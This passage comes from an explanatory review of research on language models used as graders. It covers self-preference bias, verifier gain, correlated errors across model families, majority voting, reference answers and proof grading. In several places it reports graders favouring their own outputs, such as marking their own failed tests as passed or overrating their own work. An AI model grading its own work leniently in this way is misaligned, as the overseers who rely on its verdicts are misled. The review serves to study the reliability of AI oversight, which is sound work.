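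The researchers recorded how often a grader chose its own answer in both orders of presentation. As a baseline, they took pairs of answers by two other models, designated one answer in each pair, and recorded how often the grader chose that answer in both orders. The bias is the first rate minus the baseline.

| Grader | Chose its own answer | Chose the designated answer | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
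| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 0.307 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. Llama 3.2 3B was one of the three, but it isn't a fair grader, because it almost never chose the same answer when the order was swapped. Its preferences followed position rather than content. Yang and colleagues screen for this problem by checking whether each grader can recognise the better answer when it is much better.

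Yang and colleagues intend their baseline to correct for both a grader's indecision and its taste, but it corrects only for indecision. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so the baseline comes to about half the share of pairs on which the grader is consistent. If a grader prefers long answers and writes longer ones than most models, it will choose its own more often than the baseline, even if it would treat an equally long answer from another model the same way. The threshold for equal quality is also finer than the scores allow. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average over the same answer, so one answer was probably better in some of the "equal" pairs.

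*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for graders, controls for taste more directly. It measures how much more a grader prefers a model's responses than people do, then subtracts the corresponding excess for six control graders. This removes the effect of any style that appeals to models in general. The difference was still positive for most pairs in which the grader and the author were the same model or from the same family.

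Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, also compared graders with one another. They had 12 models that accept images write captions for 4,500 pictures and score all the captions. After adjusting for each grader's generosity and the quality of each model's captions, they found that every model favoured its own. InternVL2.5-8B showed the strongest preference, scoring its own captions 3.02 standard deviations above the average for all graders. This figure measures how unusual its opinion was among the graders, not how many points it added. No value in a set of 12 can lie more than about 3.3 standard deviations from the mean, so a small bias that no other grader shared could produce almost the same figure. A weighted combination of graders reduced the bias.

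The same model can be biased towards its own output in one study and against it in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked itself down more than any other model did in Yang and colleagues' test, but it marked its own failed LiveCodeBench tests as passed 1.8 times as often as those of unrelated models. Llama 3.3 70B preferred other models' answers to everyday requests, but on MMLU it favoured its own losing answers by 23 points under Roytburg and colleagues' control. Because a model's self-preference isn't fixed, a developer has to measure it on the task at hand. Yang and colleagues also found that stronger models often had a larger bias.

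Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in models where it was strong. The grader chose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, instead of scoring each answer separately, and the answer chosen on most of the five criteria won. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

### Recognition, familiarity and length

Pombal and colleagues tested the older explanations by asking nine open-weight models whether they had written a given output. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a model recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. The corresponding ratios were 1.01 and 0.78 on HealthBench. On IFEval they were 1.16 and 1.09, with overlapping intervals.

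This fits the early link between recognition and preference, but it doesn't show which causes which. A model may accept a program as its own because it looks like what the model would have written, and may judge it correct for the same reason. Tests that change only the stated author give better evidence about the cause. Khullar and colleagues found that authorship labels had little effect on ratings of code, whereas *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that they can bias graders in both directions.

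Familiarity explained self-preference less well. If familiarity (low perplexity) were the whole cause, a grader should treat its own and other models' outputs alike when they are equally familiar. But among the most familiar quarter of LiveCodeBench outputs, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48. The ratio was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval, so little or no self-preference remained on those benchmarks. The less familiar quarters contained too few of the graders' own outputs for a reliable comparison.

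Output length was more strongly associated with the ratio. Across all 12 graders, the LiveCodeBench ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a model's own outputs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate, which again points to difficulty as part of the cause.

### Corrections to a draft and comparisons with human work

In instruction-following tasks, models show little sign of resisting valid corrections to their own work, as they might if they overrated it. When a checking program confirms that a draft breaks an instruction and that a proposed edit fixes it, models reject the edit about as often in the conversation where they wrote the draft as when they see the draft for the first time. Over 85 comparisons with models from four families, the rejection rate was 5.1 percentage points lower in the original conversation, with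 a 95% interval from 12.9 points lower to 2.7 points higher.

The sample was too small to detect a modest effect, and judging a proposed edit is easier than finding the fault. A model can overrate its draft when nobody points to a problem and still accept a good correction. When models rejected a valid edit to their own draft, they nearly always cited a supposed flaw in the edit, not a preference for their own version.

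In the most recent evidence, models preferred their own output to better human work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on the kinds of tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of these tasks.

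This is harmful self-preference in Chen, Wei and colleagues' sense, and it affects some of the strongest models available. But the cause may not be authorship, since models may favour text by any model over text by people, which Laurito and colleagues call AI–AI bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined which texts models chose in tests of that bias and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own. The models in Epoch AI's tests might have preferred another model's weak research plan to the better human one just as readily. Adding such a plan to the comparison, as Roytburg and colleagues did with losing answers, would show whether the models favour their own work in particular.

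## Checking solutions from the same model, the same family and other families

A developer can use a grader as a filter, keeping the answers it accepts and asking the author model to try again when it rejects one. Wrong answers that the grader accepts become the system's output. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this filtering helps, and whether it helps more when the grader and the author model are less closely related. They had 37 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, solve problems from nine benchmarks and grade the solutions. The benchmarks ranged from Sudoku to graduate-level science questions. Each grader reasoned in writing before accepting or rejecting a solution, and never saw the correct answer.

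### Verifier gain

The value of a filter depends on its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. If $a$ is the author model's accuracy, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a \times \mathrm{TPR}}{a \times \mathrm{TPR} + (1-a) \times \mathrm{FPR}}, \qquad \text{verifier gain} = \text{precision} - a.$$

Suppose the author model gets 60 of 100 answers right and the grader accepts 90% of the correct ones, or 54. If the grader's false positive rate is 60%, it also accepts 24 of the 40 wrong answers. Its precision is then 54/78, or 69%, a gain of 9 points over the author model's 60% accuracy. If the false positive rate is 30%, the grader accepts 12 wrong answers, so its precision is 82% and the gain is 22 points.

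Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/FPR. In the example, the odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5, and rise to 2.25 with the more lenient grader and 4.5 with the stricter one. A grader that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate has a ratio of 1 and a gain of zero, however strict it is.

Verifier gain also predicts how much accuracy improves when the author model keeps trying until the grader accepts an answer. Rejected attempts are discarded, so the share of correct answers among the final answers should match the share among all accepted answers. Lu and colleagues tested this on 144 pairs of author and grader, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain correlated with the actual improvement, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three.

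The argument holds exactly only if the author model is equally likely to succeed on every problem. Suppose it always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, precision is 75% and the verifier gain is 25 points. But resampling does not raise accuracy, because the author model never solves the other half. Verifier gain is therefore better for comparing pairs of models than for predicting how much accuracy will rise.

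### Self-grading gains least

On average, verifier gain was smallest when models graded their own solutions, larger for solutions from other models in their family, and largest for solutions from other families. Among the 21 models with post-training (the training that turns a base model into an assistant or reasoning model), those that solved more problems also accepted more of the wrong solutions written by themselves or other models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Larger models rejected fewer correct solutions, but they weren't consistently better at catching wrong ones.

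Part of the difference in gain comes from how accurate the answers are before grading. Suppose a strong model accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. If 90% of its own answers are correct, grading them yields a gain of 6 points. If 50% of other models' answers are correct, grading those yields a gain of 25 points. The false positive rates don't depend on the author's accuracy in this way, although a strong model's errors also tend to be on harder problems. The rise in these rates is therefore better evidence that strong models have trouble catching their own errors than the difference in gain is.

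The family labels are also imprecise. Lu and colleagues count a base model and its post-trained version as separate families, and their "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Some "cross-family" pairs are therefore closely related, which probably makes the advantage of an unrelated grader look smaller than it is.

To measure similarity without family labels, the researchers converted solutions by 12 of the models into numerical vectors with a text-embedding model and compared the vectors. The more similar a grader's solutions were to another model's, the more of that model's wrong solutions the grader accepted, both within and across families. Across families, verifier gain also fell significantly as similarity rose. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

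Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for factual questions. A grader can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it.

### Have reasoning models already checked their work?

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain so little from self-grading partly because they already check their work while solving. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". They found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the two families that gained more from self-grading.

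This pattern fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only four families, and the ones that check themselves are also more accurate, so they have less room to improve. A model can also write "wait" without having found an error. A better test would be to stop a single model from checking itself while it solves the problems, and measure whether a separate review then helps more.

In both Qwen families, post-training made models accept more of their own wrong solutions, and gain less from self-grading and more from grading other families. This is some further evidence for the self-checking explanation, because a model that has already removed the errors it can detect leaves behind those it can't. Less room for improvement can't explain why the models accepted more of their own wrong solutions.

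If the author model has already removed the obvious errors by checking its own work, every grader faces harder ones. But this alone doesn't explain why a grader whose solutions resemble the author's would miss more of them than a dissimilar grader would. Shared misconceptions would explain that difference.

### Repeating the same error

In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images. Each model then graded the same set of wrong answers, drawn from all six, in a fresh context that didn't say which model had written them. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than the others'. After adjustment for how permissive each grader was and how easily each model's errors passed in general, the odds that a grader accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those odds,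 a grader that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

This could happen even if the models didn't recognise their own work. A grader has already failed the questions behind its own errors, but it may know the answers to some of the questions that other models got wrong. When the models answered a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. Asking a grader to solve the problem afresh, without seeing the proposed answer, is therefore a weak check on its own work.

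Jin and colleagues also fed the grader's verdicts back to the model that wrote the answers over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but accepted by the grader, and the process corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%.

A narrower check worked somewhat better. The researchers had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then had a fresh session report that detail without seeing either answer. In a trial, this led the grader to withdraw 24% of its wrong acceptances, but also 12% of its correct ones.

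### Measuring how alike two models' mistakes are

If shared misconceptions cause the problem, a developer needs to know how alike two models' mistakes are. Raw agreement doesn't show this, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

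$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}.$$

For multiple-choice questions, observed agreement $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the chance that two models choose the same option if each picks at random according to the probabilities it assigns. It is the sum of $p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$ over the options $o$, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement for two independent models, on questions with $m$ options, is

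$$c_{\mathrm{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1},$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. The fraction covers cases in which both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option.

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and are always certain of their answers. Independent models with the same accuracy would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65.3%, of the questions. If these two agree on 80%, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would.

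Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without reference answers. They measured each grader's similarity to each graded model on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The average correlation between this similarity and the score the grader gave was 0.84. Much of this correlation came from accuracy, since more accurate models were also more similar to the graders. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, all statistically significant.

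In one case, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A grader from another developer can therefore still have this bias if the two models make similar mistakes.

Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model gained less from training on the weaker model's labels when the two were more alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

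### Accurate models share more errors

Goel and colleagues then grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, as measured by CAPA. Part of this trend could come from the models' confidence. A model that always gives 60% to the correct option and 40% to one wrong option has a CAPA of only 0.18 when compared with itself, while a model that is always certain scores 1. If more accurate models are also more certain, they will look more alike. But the researchers report the same trend with other measures of similarity, so confidence is unlikely to explain all of it.

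Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, which doesn't depend on confidence. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

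On the first leaderboard, accuracy mattered much more than having the same developer. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often, while having the same developer added 2.2 points. On the second leaderboard, the increases were 5 points for accuracy, 6.6 for a shared developer and 7.6 for a shared architecture. Some pairs of models from different companies agreed almost every time both were wrong. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.9% of such questions, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

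Mistakes in the benchmarks' answer keys may exaggerate the trend. Suppose 5% of the listed answers are wrong and two models answer all of those questions correctly. The benchmark counts these answers as shared errors. They make up a sixth of a model's apparent errors if it scores 70%, but half if it scores 90%.

Shared errors can make a grader overrate its relatives even if it has no preference for their work. Kim and colleagues had each grader mark an answer as correct whenever it matched the grader's own. The amount by which the grader overrates an author model is then

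$$\Pr(\text{both give the same wrong answer}) - \Pr(\text{author right, grader wrong}).$$

Graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because a weaker model is seldom right on questions the grader gets wrong. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong when they didn't know the answers themselves.

Stories have no answer key, so scoring them depends more on taste. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) used models trained to have different characters to score the same stories. A grader's character affected its scores, but graders favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Belonging to the same family also didn't help a grader recognise the author's character. The slight favouritism is consistent with the idea that much of graders'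 leniency towards related models on factual questions comes from shared mistakes.

### What agreement between models is worth

Developers often take agreement among several models as evidence that an answer is right. Its value depends on how independent the models' errors are. If $n$ graders' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, their average verdict is about as informative as that of

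$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent graders. However many graders a developer adds, this number can't exceed $1/\bar\rho$ if the correlation stays the same.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compares forecasting errors. Their correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models, so ten copies were equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters and ten different models to only 2.2. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine graders with an average correlation of 0.39 were equivalent to 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected number below one if their errors had been independent.

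In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models as graders by having each pick the better response in 400 pairs from RewardBench.

| Graders | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
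| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| These six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

A majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, barely above their average accuracy. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about 98% of the time. Frontier models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between frontier and open-weight models was only 0.07. Adding the weaker models to the six frontier ones doubled the effective number of graders, but the three best models still had the most accurate vote, so independent graders help only if they are also accurate enough.

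*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar problem with voting. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with 15 models guessing at random on four-option questions, that figure would be 98.7%, so it is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the models collectively know the answers.

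A model's agreement with itself can mislead too. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which models answered each question 50 times. Across models and benchmarks, the correlation between a model's agreement with itself and the correctness of its most common answer was only 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the entries. Those answers were wrong 48% of the time, hardly less often than its majority answers overall, which were wrong 52% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement less often, but when it did, it was wrong only 36% of the time.

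Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of these questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, compared with about five expected by chance. The excess was significant for Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not for Claude Opus 4.7. The sample is small, and Ding notes that some questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer listed. Stopping once a model's answers had converged still cut the number of samples by 60% without increasing errors.

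### Choosing a second reviewer

A model from another developer doesn't necessarily review work better than the model that wrote it does in a fresh session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 30 pieces of work with planted errors from *Cross-Context Review*. Reviews by GPT-5.4 did not differ significantly in F1 from those by Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the work. The much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude.

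However, the reviewers found partly different errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage over two Claude reviews may come as much from GPT-5.4's ability as from the difference between the models. An outside reviewer may also be better than Claude at catching Claude's own mistakes, but this test used only planted errors.

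## Grading answers to problems the grader cannot solve

A second model can help as a grader only if it can judge the answer, and it often cannot solve the problems that the author model fails to solve. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how grading depends on the problem's difficulty, the author model's strength and the grader's own ability to solve the problem. They used GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both author and grader. The 12 benchmarks contained 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 problems that require reasoning about a text or a scientific question.

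Every model attempted every problem 64 times. A problem's difficulty score is the share of correct attempts, averaged over the 15 models:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{G} \hat p_G(x),$$

where $\hat p_G(x)$ is model $G$'s success rate on problem $x$. A high score therefore means an easy problem. The graders then judged up to eight answers per model and problem, half of them correct where possible. They reasoned in writing before accepting or rejecting an answer, and had no answer key. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A coin flip scores 0.5, whatever the mix of answers.

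### Difficulty mainly affects correct answers

Graders accepted fewer correct answers as problems got harder, in all three subject areas. Their rejection of wrong answers showed no consistent trend.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how graders work. A grader often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one it is grading. On a hard problem its own solution is likely to be wrong, so a correct answer looks like a mistake. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini search GPT-4o's written verdicts for such errors. It found them in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. The other 61% need a different explanation. The figure covers only wrongful rejections, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4o made the same kind of error and still reached the right verdict.

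A simple model shows why this habit hurts correct answers most. Suppose a grader accepts an answer only if it matches the grader's own. Let $s$ be the chance that the grader solves the problem, and $q$ the chance that its answer matches the author's when both are wrong. Then

$$\mathrm{TPR} = s, \qquad \mathrm{FPR} = (1-s)\,q.$$

If $s$ falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the grader accepts 30% of correct answers instead of 90%. When many wrong answers are possible, $q$ might be 0.1, in which case the false positive rate rises only from 1% to 7%. Real graders also inspect the steps of a solution, so their rates differ from these.

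A grader that compares answers with its own wrong answer can do worse than chance when there are few possible answers. On a question with three options, it rejects every correct answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones, because its own answer is one of only two wrong options. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 for chance. Zhou and colleagues found scores below 0.5 on their hardest reasoning problems, some of which had three options.

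All the models accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems, but only Qwen3 8B and 32B, two reasoning models used in thinking mode, also rejected fewer wrong ones. Difficulty may therefore increase both kinds of error for graders that reason at length.

### Strong authors make errors that are harder to catch

The strength of the model that wrote the answer had the opposite effect. Graders accepted most correct answers whichever model wrote them, but they missed a much larger share of the errors made by strong models. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3 32B. If it accepts 95% of correct answers from both, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 3.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and by 1.1 for Qwen3 32B.

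The researchers compared models' solutions only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so harder problems don't explain this drop. They think strong models write coherent solutions in which an early mistake, such as a missed case, carries through without contradiction, while weak models contradict themselves, make arithmetic errors or never reach an answer. A check of wrong solutions by GPT-4.1 mini found fewer of these weak-model errors in stronger models' work.

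Shared misconceptions may contribute, since both models in the 17% figure belong to Qwen series, and so may mistakes in the answer keys.

The effect changes which models benefit from having their answers filtered. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points higher than Gemma 2 9B's, but only 2.5 points higher after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers. When strong models wrote the answers, filtering raised accuracy by at most about 10 points, and GPT-4o was little better as a filter than the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B.

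### How much the grader's own ability matters

Across all problems, models that solve more also grade better, but the relation changes with difficulty. On problems solved in 40% to 50% of attempts, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the grader's own success rate. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 32B both succeeded nearly every time, yet their balanced accuracies differed by about 0.1, so noticing a subtle flaw in someone else's argument evidently takes more than producing the right answer.

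On hard mathematics problems, better solvers were hardly better graders. Qwen3 32B solved about 60% of one group of these problems and Qwen2.5 72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7 when grading. Zhou and colleagues infer that a grader must pass some threshold of ability before its grading improves. Their data include no grader above this plateau, so they don't establish where the threshold is, or whether one exists.

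### Leniency without favouritism

A model grading its own wrong answer faces both of these disadvantages, because it often can't solve the problem, and the error comes from a model exactly as able as the grader.

The matching model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a grader can solve 60% of the problems that another model got wrong, and that when it fails, it gives the other model's wrong answer 30% of the time. It then accepts 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the other model's errors. On problems that it got wrong itself, suppose it succeeds 20% of the time on a second attempt, and that when it fails again, it repeats its first answer 80% of the time. It then accepts 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of its own errors. This is about five times the rate for the other model's errors, even though the grader doesn't use any information about who wrote the answer. These numbers are invented, but the 80% is close to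 the rate in Jin and colleagues' medical test.

The same grader would also accept more of its own correct answers, since it can usually solve those problems again. Researchers usually interpret a grader's accepting more of its own answers, both right and wrong, as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues' control, which substitutes another model's losing answer to the same question, removes only part of the problem, because it keeps $s$ the same but $q$ is still higher for the grader's own answer. Hiding the author's name wouldn't help either, because the grader would still lack information that it can't supply itself.

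### Giving the grader a correct answer

A reference answer is the most direct source of such information. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a reference helps on 200 questions, most of them about business and finance. Six models answered the questions, and analysts with finance degrees marked the answers. Five of the models then had to pick the correct answer from pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. They did this with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with one written by a person.

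The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the analysts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Grader | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
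| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

If chance agreement is 50%, GPT-4o chose correctly about 89% of the time on questions it could answer itself and about 65% of the time on questions it could not. Giving it a reference answer from a human nearly closed that gap, while giving it its own answer as the reference helped only where that answer was right. With human references, even the small Qwen2.5 7B agreed with the analysts better than GPT-4o did with its own answers as references.

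When the models graded single answers, they accepted more of their own wrong answers than of other models'. The gap was large when the grader had no reference answer or used its own answer as the reference, and smaller when it had a human reference. This fits the idea that shared errors cause much of the leniency. It doesn't rule out favouritism, since a clear reference also leaves a biased grader less room to favour its own answers.

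A reference answer has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. References written by GPT-4o and verified by people worked about as well as those written by people, while a slightly wrong reference could be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 references they took from MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3.

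A grader may also ignore its reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that graders often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with their beliefs. The researchers had deliberately swapped in implausible references, which would be sensible to question outside a test. But the same tendency could lead a grader to overrule a correct reference when its own belief is false.

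Reference answers help most when only one answer is acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a grader's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with the relevant knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer. Part of the gain from the reference comes from matching, because a correct answer repeats it. In a separate test on summaries, where many versions are acceptable, a reference led the grader to flag more correct sentences as errors, though the increase was not statistically robust.

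### How closely solving and judging are linked

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models grade answers by three weaker models on 21 tasks. They concluded that a model's ability to answer a question is only weakly linked to its ability to judge answers to it, which seems to contradict Krumdick and colleagues.

Their F1 scores do not by themselves establish a strong link between solving a problem and grading answers to it, because the F1 score also depends on how many of the answers are correct. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% on questions it could answer and 33% on the rest. But weaker models also tend to get right the questions that a strong model finds easy. A grader that accepted everything would get the same two scores if 80% of the answers were correct in the first group and 20% in the second. Most of the graders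 did lean towards accepting. On average, the share of answers they accepted exceeded the share that were correct by 11 to 22 percentage points.

Lin and colleagues calculated the correlation between a grader answering a question correctly and judging an answer to it correctly, after removing the linear effect of whether the judged answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of grader and dataset, and never above 0.5.

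A correlation this low can still accompany a large difference in accuracy. On Krumdick and colleagues' pairs, GPT-4o could answer roughly 68% of the questions, and it judged with roughly 89% accuracy on those and 65% on the others. With these figures, the correlation between answering and judging is only 0.29, although the error rate triples on questions the grader can't answer. The two papers are therefore more compatible than their conclusions suggest.

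Lin and colleagues also gave each grader its own answer as a reference. This raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average, because the grader mostly checked whether the two answers matched. On MMLU-Pro, it improved grading by models that could answer more than half of the questions and worsened grading by the others. They warn that errors in the reference carry over into the verdict. The method is nearly useless for self-grading, because the answer being graded is also the reference and so always matches it.

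### Proofs and professional work

Many of these experiments used older models and questions with short answers. Proofs are harder to grade, since one gap can invalidate an argument that looks complete. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), experts planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions that they graded from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. Without a reference, no model exceeded 0.53. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model was still below 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education.

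A reference solution helped graders less here than it did on finance questions, even though the flawed proofs were edited versions of the reference. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 8B graded better without it. Some graders were also very generous, even with the reference and marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many on average, and Kimi K2.5 gave about 2.2 too many.

Deciding only whether a proof passes is easier. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave graders a reference solution and compared their decisions on 200 olympiad proofs with those of human experts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts on 87.5% of the proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84%. A grader that failed every proof would have agreed with them on 71.5%. The differences between the three models were within the margin of error, but GPT-OSS-120B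 cost about a hundredth as much as Claude.

Grayzel contrasts this with a 2026 paper by Naik and colleagues, in which cheap graders without references trailed the best models by about 10% in accuracy. A reference apparently gives the grader information it would otherwise have to get by solving the problem. Neither proof study tested whether models grade their own proofs differently from those of other models.

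Ospanov and colleagues point out that new research usually comes with no reference solution. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but most professional work has no equivalent check. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial modelling tasks, a detailed rubric raised the correlation between a model's grades and experts' from 0.20 to 0.62, but the grader still consistently overrated the work. *FrontierFinance* left Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of one comparison because its grader showed significant bias in evaluating its own work.

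### Why calibration on easy problems doesn't carry over

Developers usually check a grader on problems with known answers, which tend to be easier than the problems they need it for. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 answers to easy problems to measure how often an answer the grader accepts is correct, then assumes the same rate for hard problems. The numbers below are invented but follow the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found.

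| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Hard problems, strong author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 1,000 | 900 | 300 | 300 |
| Correct answers accepted | 855 (95%) | 210 (70%) | 210 (70%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50 (50%) | 350 (50%) | 560 (80%) |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 94% | 38% | 27% |

The developer would learn that "accept" means a 94% chance of being correct. On hard problems that figure is 56 points too high, and with a strong author it is 67 points too high. Most of the 56-point gap arises because fewer answers are correct to begin with. If the grader still accepted 95% of the correct answers, 45% of the accepted ones would be right. Adjusting for the lower success rate would help, but the developer would have to know that rate, and the adjustment would not account for the change in the grader's error rates.

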